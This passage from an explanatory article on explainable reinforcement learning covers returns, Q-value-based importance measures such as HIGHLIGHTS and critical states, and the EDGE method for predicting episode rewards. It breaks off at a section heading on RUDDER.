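# Reward and return prediction as an explanation of reinforcement-learning agents' decisions

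## Rewards, returns and the questions they can answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. Nobody labels the right action in advance, and the reward for a good choice may arrive long after the choice. The introduction *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field as the study of learning under delayed consequences. One of its examples is a language model that may have to write several steps of reasoning before it reaches a final answer.

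Most modern agents choose their actions with a neural network, and people can't tell from the network's weights why the agent chose an action. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to provide those reasons. Some of its methods predict how much reward follows from an action, or from a whole run of behaviour, and use the prediction to explain why the agent acted as it did or why the run ended well or badly. The agent being explained is called the *target agent*.

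### A game with three steps

An invented game can illustrate the terms. The agent starts in a hall with a key on the floor. Taking the key gives a reward of −1, and leaving it gives 0. The agent then enters a corridor that splits into two passages, both leading to a locked door. The left passage holds a coin that gives a reward of 2, and the right one is empty. At the door, the agent can only push. If it has the key, the door opens 80% of the time and gives a reward of 10; the other 20% of the time, the lock jams and the reward is 0. Without the key, the door never opens. One complete run from hall to door is an *episode*.

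A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Suppose that training has produced a policy that always takes the key and always goes left. In an episode where the lock works, the rewards are −1, 2 and 10. The *return* from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

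Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the hall is −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.9. The return is 11 from the corridor and 10 from the door.

Discounting has two purposes, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours rewards that come sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent is myopic and considers only the next reward. A myopic agent would not pick up the key in this game, since doing so loses a point immediately. Picking it up increases the return only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.35. Discounting also reduces the effect of late rewards on the return from early steps. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation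 Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a path through a grid that ends in a penalty of −20, which lowers the return from step 8 far more than the return from step 0.

The return describes one episode, so it depends partly on luck. When the lock jams, the same policy gets a return of only 0.8 from the hall. To judge an action, one needs its *Q-value*, which is the expected, or average, return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards.

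$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

In the hall, taking the key has a Q-value of 7.28 and leaving it has a Q-value of 1.8, which is the discounted reward from the coin. In the corridor, with the key, going left has a Q-value of 9.2 and going right has a Q-value of 7.2. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ gives the expected return from a state when the policy makes every choice, including the first. This policy always takes the key, so the value of the hall is also 7.28.

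These figures are exact because the game is tiny and its rules are known. A real agent has to estimate them from experience. In many designs, a component called the *critic* makes the estimates, while another, the actor, holds the policy and selects the actions. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic as sending the actor an error signal, which the actor uses to improve. If the critic values standing at the door with the key at 8, the reward of 10 for opening the door gives an error of +2, and a jammed lock gives an error of −8. Over many episodes these errors average out to zero (four of +2 for each −8), and the estimate settles. After training, the agent would play exactly the same if the critic were deleted, which matters for what the critic's numbers can explain.

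### Two questions, and a third that saliency maps answer

Q-values can explain why an agent chose an action in a particular state by comparing the expected returns of the available actions. The agent took the key because it expected a return of 7.28 with it and 1.8 without it. The explanation can also compare chances of success. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe work by Cruz and colleagues that uses a memory of past episodes to report, for instance, that the chosen action gives an 85% probability of finishing the task and the alternative 38%.

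The question "Which steps decided the result?" is about a finished episode. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues objected that existing methods explained individual actions but could not show which moments in a game its final reward depended on. They sought the time steps that contribute most to that reward, which they called *critical steps*. The reward received at each step is a poor guide to which steps are critical. In the key game, the big reward arrives at the door, where the agent had no choice to make. The hall has the worst reward in the episode, even though what the agent did there made the door worth pushing.

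The two questions can have different answers. In the corridor, the coin is a good reason to go left. But if "the result" means whether the door opened, the corridor did not affect it, and if it means the total score, the corridor contributed 2 of the 11 points. Somebody who wants to know why an agent lost may therefore learn little from explanations of its individual actions, even accurate ones.

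A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an input that influenced the agent's action. In a method described in the survey by Milani and colleagues, Greydanus and colleagues blur one area of the picture at a time and measure how much the policy changes. If the agent walks straight on when the key in the picture of the hall is blurred, the map marks the key as important. It might mark the same area for an agent that had learned to avoid keys. The map doesn't show what the agent stood to gain, or whether its choice affected the outcome. Milani and colleagues, drawing on work by Atrey and colleagues, add that the conclusions people draw from saliency maps are highly subjective. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) notes that some variants trace the value function instead of the policy. These variants take expected reward into account, but they still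 only highlight features and don't show which steps mattered.

Researchers have not settled on names for these distinctions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The last two categories roughly match the two questions above. Cheng and colleagues call methods that search for critical steps "state-level" and saliency methods "feature-level". Milani and colleagues' survey groups EDGE with methods that split the reward into parts, although Guo and colleagues, who developed EDGE, had presented it as fundamentally different from those methods. Checking which question each method answers is therefore safer than relying on its label.

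### Three quantities to predict

"Predicting reward" can mean at least three things, and an explanation may be right about one of them and wrong about another.

The simplest kind of reward is the environment's own, the points that the game actually awards. A prediction of this reward is a claim about the world and the agent's behaviour in it, and anyone can check it by playing the episode out.

Another is the output of a *learned reward function*, a model of reward that developers fit to human judgements or demonstrations because they cannot write the reward down themselves. Suppose people watch recordings of the key game and say which of two episodes they prefer, and a model learns to reproduce their choices. Keys and open doors appear together in the recordings, so the model might give a high score to any agent that carries a key. An observer could then predict the model's output perfectly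 and still be wrong about what people would approve of. A learned reward function can also serve as an explanation itself. Milani and colleagues cite Bica and colleagues, who modelled an expert's reward function as preferences over alternative outcomes to show the trade-offs behind the expert's actions.

The remaining quantity is the agent's own value estimate. It is a product of training and can be out of date. Imagine that after training somebody changes the lock so that the key never works. The agent's estimates in the hall are still 7.28 for taking the key and 1.8 for leaving it. The true figures are now 0.8 and 1.8, so the agent would do better to leave the key alone. If the agent acts on its estimates, then the outdated 7.28 is the correct explanation of why it takes the key, and the true 0.8 is the correct explanation of why the episode goes badly. A method that reports only one of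 the two figures answers only one of the two questions. (Neither figure by itself settles what the agent's behaviour in fact pursues, its *learned objective*, which may differ from the reward it trained on.)

### Inside the agent or outside it

A *return predictor* is any model that outputs an expected reward or return. What it can explain depends heavily on where it sits.

A *built-in predictor* is one whose output the agent uses to choose its actions. The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the standard case: as Cheng and colleagues explain in their survey, the network outputs a Q-value for every possible action and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Other agents plan with predicted rewards. In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026), a planner considers a sequence of future actions, uses a learned model to predict the state after each one, predicts the reward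 $\hat{r}$ for each transition, and gives the sequence a score over its $H$ steps:

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat{r}_{k+1}$$

Such an agent's predictions help cause its actions, but they do not explain everything it does while it is learning. The agent follows the planner with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an action at random. In that work, $\epsilon$ starts at 1 and falls towards 0.1 as the agent gains experience. Nearly every action is therefore random at first, and about one in ten is still random late in learning. The only true explanation for these actions is the random draw, not the predictions.

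A *post-hoc explanation* comes from outside the agent, after training. An observer records episodes, fits a return predictor to them, and derives the explanation from the fitted model. This predictor had no part in the agent's choices, so accurate predictions do not guarantee *fidelity*, the term researchers use for how well an explanation matches what drives the agent's behaviour or its return. For example, if the key game displayed a small key icon from the corridor onwards, an observer's model could predict the score very well from the icon and credit the corridor instead of the hall, where the agent made the decision.

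The critic falls between these cases. It shaped the policy during training, but it does not choose actions, so it is not a built-in predictor in the sense used here. Its estimates are stronger evidence about why training produced this policy than about why the trained agent moves left at a particular moment.

A built-in predictor is not necessarily interpretable. Saulières calls an explanation *intrinsic* when the policy is readable by design, such as a set of rules. A DQN has a built-in predictor, but it is still an opaque network, so its outputs show that one action scores higher than another but not why. Guo and colleagues designed EDGE's prediction model to be readable, but they fit it to an already trained agent from the outside, so its explanation is post-hoc.

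### What each method needs

EDGE is an acronym taken loosely from "Strategy-level Explanation of Drl aGEnts", where DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning. The name is unrelated to the edges in the graphs that textbooks, including *Reinforcement Learning*, often use to represent reinforcement-learning problems. In those graphs, the nodes are states and the edges are actions with their rewards.

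Guo and colleagues designed EDGE for an observer who sees states, actions and rewards but has no access to the policy network or the value function. Their "final reward" is the last reward in games that give rewards only at the end, and the undiscounted total in games that give rewards along the way. For the lucky episode of the key game, it would be 11, not 8.9. Two later methods, AIRS and the Deep State Identifier, also work from recorded episodes. All three methods depend on the quality of the recordings, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their survey, and have limited ability to judge states that the recordings do not contain. *StateMask*, published by Cheng, Wu and colleagues in 2023, instead runs the agent live, replaces some of its actions with random ones, and looks for the steps where this does little harm to the final reward.

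Other methods need access to the agent's internals or control over its design. Ranking states by the gap between their best and worst Q-values requires the Q-function. *Reward decomposition* splits the reward, and hence the Q-value, into named parts that add up to the whole. It has to be built into the agent, because the designer must choose the parts before training begins.

| Method | What it predicts or measures | Access it needs |
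|---|---|---|
| EDGE | Final reward of an episode | Recorded states, actions and rewards |
| AIRS | Contribution of each state to the final reward | Recorded episodes |
| Deep State Identifier | Return of an episode, and its sensitivity to hidden states | Recorded episodes |
| StateMask | Change in final reward when random actions replace the agent's own | The agent running in its environment |
| Ranking by Q-values | The agent's own value estimates | The Q-function |
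| Reward decomposition | A separate Q-value for each kind of reward | The reward function, before training |

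## What makes a step important

An observer who can read an agent's Q-values can look for critical steps without fitting a new model, by using a simple formula to score how much each state matters. Researchers have proposed several such formulas and tend to call the resulting score "importance", but the formulas measure different things and can rank the same states differently.

### Three states, several rankings

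Suppose that an agent has three actions in every state and always takes the one with the highest Q-value. In state X the Q-values are 10, 10 and 10. In state Y they are 10, 9 and 0, and in state V they are 6, 0 and 0. (The letter V is only a label here and does not stand for the value function.)

The crudest measure of a state's importance is its value. By this measure, X and Y tie at 10, and V comes last. Value is a poor guide to which decisions matter, since the agent could take any action in X and lose nothing. In the key game from the previous section, this measure would rank the hall (7.28) below both the corridor (9.2) and the door (8), even though the hall is where the agent decides about the key.

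Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, needed a measure that would ignore states like X. They studied a trained agent that teaches another agent by suggesting actions, but can do so only a limited number of times. Advice is wasted where every action is equally good, so they had the teacher wait for states with a large spread between the best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

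They took the formula from Clouse, who had used it to approximate a learner's confidence. In Pac-Man, the spread rose and fell in sharp peaks during an episode. It also oscillated in Mountain Car, where a weak car rocks back and forth to build enough momentum to climb a hill, even though no single move there wins or loses. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) later used the same formula to choose which parts of an agent's play to show people. The spread is 10 in Y, 6 in V and 0 in X. In the key game, it is 5.48 in the hall, 2 in the corridor and 0 at the door.

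Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average action instead. They called a state critical if acting randomly there would turn out much worse than acting optimally, which for $n$ actions means that this gap exceeds a chosen threshold:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

The average is 2 in V and 6.33 in Y. The gap is therefore 4 in V and 3.67 in Y, so V now ranks first.

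Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, arrived at a similar comparison by changing the agent's task. They added a lazy mode, in which the agent leaves the decision to a given default policy. The agent incurs a penalty whenever it acts for itself, so it should do so only where its own choice gains more than the penalty. The *lazy gap* is that gain, the best Q-value minus the expected Q-value under the default policy. If the default picks uniformly at random, the lazy gap equals the gap from the average. Another default can give quite different gaps. For example, one that always took the middle action on each list would give a gap of 1 in Y and 6 in V.

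A further measure starts from the action $a$ that the agent actually takes and gives the expected loss if a different action, chosen at random, replaces it:

$$L(s) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} Q(s,b)$$

Cheng and colleagues built StateMask on this idea but measure the change in reward by running the agent instead of reading it from Q-values. The loss is 6 in V and 5.5 in Y.

Another version compares the best action only with the second-best, and gives V a score of 6 and Y a score of 1. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on summarizing how two agents differ, takes this version from Huber and colleagues for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline.

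| Measure | X (10, 10, 10) | Y (10, 9, 0) | V (6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-value | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Best minus worst | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Best minus average | 0 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Loss from a random replacement | 0 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Best minus second best | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. If the agent always takes its best action, the replacement loss is $n/(n-1)$ times the gap from a uniform average, so the two measures rank states identically unless the number of available actions varies between states, as it does in Pac-Man. With only two actions, the spread equals the replacement loss and is twice the gap from the average, so the spread can give a different ranking only when there are three or more actions.

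### What the numbers mean

The spread measures how much return the agent would lose by taking the worst action instead of the best. Someone supervising a robot near a cliff may want to know this. In a state with ten actions, nine worth 10 and one worth 0, the spread is 10, the same as Y's and higher than V's. The gap between the best action and the average is only 1, since a random action would almost always be fine. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the spread may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one.

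The gap from the average measures how much skill is worth in a state, compared with having none. The replacement loss measures how much of the return depends on the agent's own action, and the gap to the runner-up measures how much better that action was than the next best one. In Y, the agent has two good actions and must avoid one terrible one, whereas in V only one action is any good. Which of the two is "more important" depends on whether one is more worried about blunders or about how few good actions there are.

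These measures are all built from expected returns, so none of them describes a particular episode. In the key game, the hall has a spread of 5.48 whether the lock later works or jams. But when the lock jams, the agent's return would have been 1 higher without the key.

The measures also assume that the agent makes a single change and then returns to its usual policy. A wrong turn in an open maze may add only the two steps needed to come back, so every turn on a long route can look unimportant even if the route as a whole earned the reward. This may partly explain a complaint in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a small version of Pac-Man where the goal was to eat food, the spread picked out positions directly next to the food. Whether the player ate it or moved away made a large difference there, but one would not expect the player to need guidance at those positions.

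Discounting can hide early decisions too. With a discount factor of 0.35, the Q-values in the hall of the key game are 0.68 for taking the key and 0.70 for leaving it, a spread of 0.02, while the spread in the corridor is still 2. Without discounting, the hall's spread would be 7. Judging importance by a short-sighted agent's Q-values would therefore highlight the coin and overlook the choice about the key, which determined whether the door could open.

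### Summarising an agent in a few clips

Amir and Amir wanted to help people judge an agent without watching it for hours. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, calculates the spread in every state as the agent plays. In their experiments, the agent played 50 games and the algorithm kept five clips. Each clip contained 40 states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. Once the summary was full, a new state replaced the one with the lowest spread only if its own spread was higher. After selecting a state, the algorithm skipped the next 50 so that clips wouldn't overlap.

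Five clips chosen this way may all show the same kind of scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar clip in the summary and replaces that clip only if the new state has a larger spread. A moderately important scene can then stay in the summary if nothing else resembles it.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. For comparison, the same people judged clips from the start of play and clips chosen at random.

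Viewers' odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips especially misled viewers about the best agent, perhaps because it took more risks early on and they thought it was about to lose. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, but in a follow-up with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips for all the pairs. For the two weaker agents, the hardest pair to compare, the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. There was no significant difference between the two methods for the other pairs.

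People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the follow-up, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

Another worry is that the clips make the agent look better than it is. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes states with the largest differences in Q-value as representative of an agent's best performance, and looks for additional kinds of moments that would also reveal its limitations. The Pac-Man results suggest that clips chosen by Q-value differences can sometimes reveal limitations too. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a scene where a ghost caught it, and participants often mentioned that scene when they explained their choice. But the formula doesn't select for failures,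 so a summary includes them only if they happen near a state where the agent's Q-values differ widely.

Huang and colleagues tested a safety-related use, deciding when to take control from a self-driving car. They trained one policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000 on a simulated highway. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. The researchers took the most critical tenth of states from 10,000 steps of driving by each policy, sorted them into ten groups of similar scenes and showed the most critical scene from each group.

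Sixty people saw either these scenes, a one-minute recording or randomly chosen scenes, and then said how likely they were to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy. Their trust ratings for the two policies differed in the same direction, but not significantly. They were also less likely than the other groups to take over from either policy in critical situations. This is desirable where the policy can cope, but the scenes also increased people's reliance on the policy with known faults.

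Such summaries have become a standard tool. Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy through sequences of play and eight that use critical states, and finds that the definition of a critical state varies among the eight. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) likewise notes that the definition of importance changes with the environment. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a work on summarising policies in text, still used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for its user study. The two experiments above support the claim that clips chosen by Q-values help people compare policies, but neither tested whether the selected moments had decided the result of a game.

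### When the values are missing, blurred or wrong

Some agents do not have Q-values that an observer can read. Cheng and colleagues designed StateMask to work by observing states and querying the policy for actions, without access to the value function or the inside of the policy network. Huang and colleagues offer two substitutes for Q-values. If the agent has a critic that estimates only the value of states, an observer can try each action for one step and combine the reward with the critic's estimate for the next state. If there is no critic, the observer can measure the randomness of the policy's choices and treat a state as critical when the policy puts most of the probability on a few actions.

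The one-step method needs a simulator or something similar, and its accuracy depends on the critic's. The randomness method has a more serious problem, because a strong preference for one action doesn't mean the choice matters much. A policy that always steps left to collect a tiny coin looks as decisive as one that always swerves to avoid a wall. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by training their policies with an extra reward for acting randomly, which discourages firm preferences where the choice hardly matters. They note that ordinary training may produce a policy that is nearly deterministic everywhere, so that every state looks critical. Even with the extra reward, they found Q-values more reliable than randomness, because a policy could exploit quirks of the environment, such as limits that clip extreme actions, to seem more random than it was.

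The same caution applies when observers use a policy network's outputs in the spread formula. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes labelling a state as critical when the gap between the network's highest and lowest action scores exceeds a threshold. That gap is a difference in expected return if the scores are Q-values, but only a strength of preference if they are probabilities.

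Cheng and colleagues' more fundamental objection to value-based methods is that an agent's value function does not always reflect how important a state is to the final reward. One reason is that critics often give neighbouring states similar values, and those values are often accurate. If an agent walks down an empty corridor with a discount factor of 0.99, the value of each step is 1% lower than that of the next. Ranking states by high value will therefore select a whole stretch of the corridor and can't single out a decision in it.

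The spread avoids this problem because it compares actions within one state. But if the observer calculates the Q-values from a critic's estimates of the next states, any blurring between those states shrinks the spread. Suppose the three actions in Y lead to states that are truly worth 10, 9 and 0, with no reward on the way and negligible discounting. A critic that estimates them at 8, 7.5 and 5 gives Y a spread of 3. If the critic is accurate for V, Y falls from first place to second. So the objection applies strongly to high value and to Q-values derived from a blurred critic. It applies less to a network that has learned to distinguish actions directly, although such a network can blur them too.

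Value networks have trouble evaluating states that look alike but lead to very different rewards. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, used this weakness to find key decisions. They gave the agent a second memory that stores states the network evaluates badly, together with separate value estimates. The agent combines the network's and the memory's estimates, giving the memory more weight when the current state closely resembles a stored one. After training, they ran a test episode and listed the stored states that had supplied more than half of the value estimate, along with the actions taken. In two grid worlds with penalty squares, the lists looked sensible on inspection and left out many of the agent's moves. They also report that such lists can help new agents learn faster. However, the method selects states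 that are hard to evaluate, and the choice of action in such a state might still make no difference, as in X.

Finally, the values may be wrong, and random errors alone can make a state look important. If each of the three estimates in X had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the spread would average about 1.7 instead of 0. With ten equally good actions, it would average about 3.1. Poorly trained agents are likely to have worse estimates, and Amir and Amir warn that such agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. In their first experiment, people significantly preferred the HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for the best agent. Amir and Amir mention inaccurate Q-values as a possible reason, though the weaker agents also had fewer skills to show.

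Huang and colleagues think a policy's errors about which states are critical can be useful. If a car's values indicate that stopping at a red light is not critical, a passenger has reason to worry about the car. Two of the critical states they showed for the less-trained driving policy were harmless, which could have served as a warning. They leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states, though they suspect it would fail in situations unlike its training.

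This works only if people notice the errors. In a separate experiment with 72 people, Huang and colleagues prepared sets of critical states from the game Pong, each set with at most one fault. People trusted the policy much less after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state. Leaving out a critical state, or including a harmless one, did not significantly lower their ratings.

As with the broken lock in the key game, it also matters whether the agent acts on the faulty values. If it does, an outdated spread still explains its choices. If the values come from a critic used only during training, the spread may not explain even the agent's choices.

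Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that a summary doesn't depend on one agent's mistakes. That should better identify which moments matter in the task, but it would also remove some of the evidence about what the agent being summarized has failed to learn.

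## Models that predict the final reward from a whole episode

The measures in the previous section average over everything that might follow a state, and most need the agent's Q-values. An observer who has only recordings can instead fit a model that predicts the final reward from a whole episode, and then examine which steps the prediction depends on. EDGE, RUDDER, AIRS and the Deep State Identifier all work this way. They derive a step's importance from the prediction in different ways, but all face the difficulty that a step can reveal the result without having affected it.

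### How EDGE turns an episode into a prediction

EDGE starts from $N$ recorded episodes of the target agent. Episode $i$ consists of the state $s_t^{(i)}$ and action $a_t^{(i)}$ at each step $t$ from 1 to $T$, and the final reward $y_i$.

Guo and colleagues first considered simpler designs. One was to train an ordinary neural network to predict $y_i$ and apply a saliency method to it, but they expected the saliency method to introduce its own errors. Another was a network with an attention layer, which multiplies each step of the input by a weight before a second network makes the prediction. These weights are an unreliable explanation because the second network can process the weighted steps in any way, so a heavily weighted step may have little effect on the prediction. EDGE instead does the complicated processing first and ends with a weighted sum that people can read.

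First, a recurrent neural network reads the episode step by step, combining each state and action with its summary of the earlier steps. At each step it outputs an embedding $h_t^{(i)}$, a short list of numbers that represents the episode up to that point. The list has four numbers in the Atari game Pong and eight in two games between simulated robots. A small extra network converts the last embedding, $h_T^{(i)}$, into an embedding $e^{(i)}$ of the whole episode.

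A Gaussian process then turns each step into a single number. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$. EDGE uses a common one:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x')^{\top}\Theta\,(x-x')\right)$$

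The learned matrix $\Theta$ controls how quickly the covariance falls as the inputs move apart. Identical inputs have a kernel value of 1 and therefore the same function value. Inputs that are far apart have a kernel value near 0, so their function values are almost independent.

EDGE adds two such processes together. One compares individual steps and the other compares whole episodes:

$$F_{i,t} = \alpha_{\text{step}}\, f_{\text{step}}\!\left(h_t^{(i)}\right) + \alpha_{\text{ep}}\, f_{\text{ep}}\!\left(e^{(i)}\right)$$

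The numbers $\alpha_{\text{step}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{ep}}$ set the strength of each part. The covariance between step $t$ of episode $i$ and step $k$ of episode $j$ is then

$$\alpha_{\text{step}}^2\, k_{\text{step}}\!\left(h_t^{(i)},h_k^{(j)}\right) + \alpha_{\text{ep}}^2\, k_{\text{ep}}\!\left(e^{(i)},e^{(j)}\right)$$

Guo and colleagues included the second term because episodes from one agent resemble each other in ways that a model processing each episode separately would not capture.

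Finally, EDGE predicts the reward as a weighted sum over the steps:

$$y_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t F_{i,t} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The weights $w_t$ are the explanation, and the steps with the largest weights are the critical ones. For games that end in a win or a loss, each result $c$ has its own row of weights $W_{c,t}$, and a softmax function converts the two sums into probabilities. Training also includes a lasso penalty, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values and so pushes many of them towards zero.

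Fitting a Gaussian process exactly requires inverting the matrix of covariances between all its inputs, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of inputs. The Pong data contain 21,500 training episodes of 200 steps, or 4.3 million inputs. EDGE therefore uses a small number of *inducing points*, artificial inputs whose positions it learns. If $u$ holds the function's values at the inducing points, the expected values at the recorded steps are $K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}u$, where $K_{ZZ}$ contains the covariances among the inducing points and $K_{XZ}$ those between the steps and the inducing points. This requires inverting only $K_{ZZ}$. Guo and colleagues used 100 inducing points for Pong and 600 for each of the robot games.

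The values in $u$ are unknown, so training looks for a normal distribution $q(u)$ that approximates what the recordings imply about them. It does so by raising a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded results:

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\left[\log p(y \mid f)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the function's values at all recorded steps, and $q(f)$ is the distribution that $q(u)$ implies for them. The first term is higher when the model predicts the results well. The second term, which discourages overfitting, measures how far $q(u)$ has moved from $p(u)$, the distribution that the kernel implies before any results are known. Gradient-based training adjusts the encoder, kernels, weights and inducing points together. When the results are wins or losses, the first term has no exact formula, so EDGE estimates it from random samples.

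### What the weights pick out

In a winning episode of Pong, EDGE gave the highest importance to the steps where the agent hit the ball. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agent won by sending a difficult ball off the side and into a corner. In a losing episode, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball, and they concluded that the agent had been caught out of position. But the agent would have moved out of position earlier, so this diagnosis goes beyond the steps EDGE marked.

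In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In an episode the runner won, the steps identified as important showed it escaping the blocker and crossing the line. The escape helps explain the win, but crossing the line adds little because that is how the game defines a win for the runner.

In a more revealing example, the runner faces an opponent trained to exploit it. This blocker has learned to fall to the ground, and seeing it do so makes the runner fall too. The steps with the blocker's odd behaviour had the highest weights in a losing episode and lower weights in a winning one. This led Guo and colleagues to guess that the runner would do better if it could not see the blocker at those steps. They tested the guess by hiding the blocker, and the runner's win rate rose. The evidence that seeing the blocker contributed to the losses comes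 from this test rather than from the weights.

A user study gave mixed results. Guo and colleagues showed 30 people episodes from a well-trained runner and from one overfitted to a single opponent. With EDGE's explanations, 11 of 15 people identified the better runner, against 10 of 15 with saliency maps. However, when all 30 saw both kinds of explanation for the same episodes, 21 found EDGE's more helpful for understanding why the agent had succeeded or failed. The reported p-value of 0.008 is the probability that *more* than 21 people would choose EDGE by chance. The probability for 21 or more is about 0.021, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. This preference doesn't show that EDGE's explanations were correct, because people can find a wrong explanation helpful.

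### What a weight can and cannot show

Each weight $w_t$ applies to step $t$ of every episode. If the agent hits the ball at step 60 in one episode and at step 75 in another, a large weight on step 60 marks the hit in the first and a ball in mid-flight in the second. Separate weights for wins and losses help a little, but two wins still get the same explanation. Guo and colleagues also pad the recordings of each game to a common length. Where they add the padding affects what a step number means, because padding at the front would align episodes by their endings and padding at the back would align them by their beginnings.

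The same step numbers can matter across games when the games start from similar states and follow the same policy. In new games of Pong, forcing random actions at 30 step numbers chosen by EDGE cut the agent's win rate by about 65 percentage points. One list of step numbers would be much less useful in a game where the decisive moment comes at unpredictable times.

Guo and colleagues offer two ways to tailor the explanation to an episode. The first starts from the steps with the largest shared weights and adds other steps of the same episode that correlate strongly with them according to the step-level kernel. Guo and colleagues reason that correlated steps tend to jointly affect the result. But the kernel measures how similar two steps' embeddings are, and these can be similar even if only one of the steps affected the result.

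The second, called EDGE x, replaces the fixed weights with weights that a small neural network computes from the episode's embeddings. An added penalty keeps the weights from changing much when the input changes slightly. Guo and colleagues applied this version only to games with wins and losses. Its predictions were slightly less accurate in two of the three games, falling from 99.7% to 98.9% in Kick-And-Defend, where a kicker shoots at a keeper. Its explanations also did slightly worse on the fidelity test, and the researchers suspect overfitting. The fixed weights got a perfect stability score, but only because they don't depend on the episode, so adding noise to it cannot change them.

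The encoder creates a different problem, because the embedding $h_t$ summarises everything up to step $t$. A weight on step 150 may therefore reflect information about a decision at step 20 that the network has carried forward. The explanation would then point to the step where the model used the information, possibly long after the agent made the decision.

The episode-level part makes the weights harder still to interpret. It has the same value at every step of an episode, so the weighted sum splits as follows:

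$$\sum_t w_t F_{i,t} = \alpha_{\text{step}} \sum_t w_t f_{\text{step}}\!\left(h_t^{(i)}\right) + \alpha_{\text{ep}}\, f_{\text{ep}}\!\left(e^{(i)}\right) \sum_t w_t$$

The last term depends on the weights only through their total. If the episode-level part does most of the predicting, the recordings provide little information about how to divide that total among the steps. The lasso penalty doesn't determine the division either, since it is the same for any positive weights with the same total. The episode-level part could plausibly do most of the predicting, because in Pong and Kick-And-Defend the episode embeddings formed two clusters, one of wins and one of losses. Guo and colleagues took the clusters as a sign that EDGE had captured the relations between episodes, but the clusters also mean that the embedding of a whole episode is almost enough to predict its result.

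Accurate prediction does not resolve any of this. EDGE predicted 99.9% of results correctly in Pong, but its input includes the end of each episode, which usually shows who won. Low accuracy is more informative, since a model can't explain a result it can't predict. The network that Guo and colleagues used for saliency methods scored 88.9% in Pong, but it had learned to favour wins and could not recognise losses. EDGE's advantage over the saliency methods in that game is therefore partly due to that network's poor predictions.

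### RUDDER and the change in the prediction

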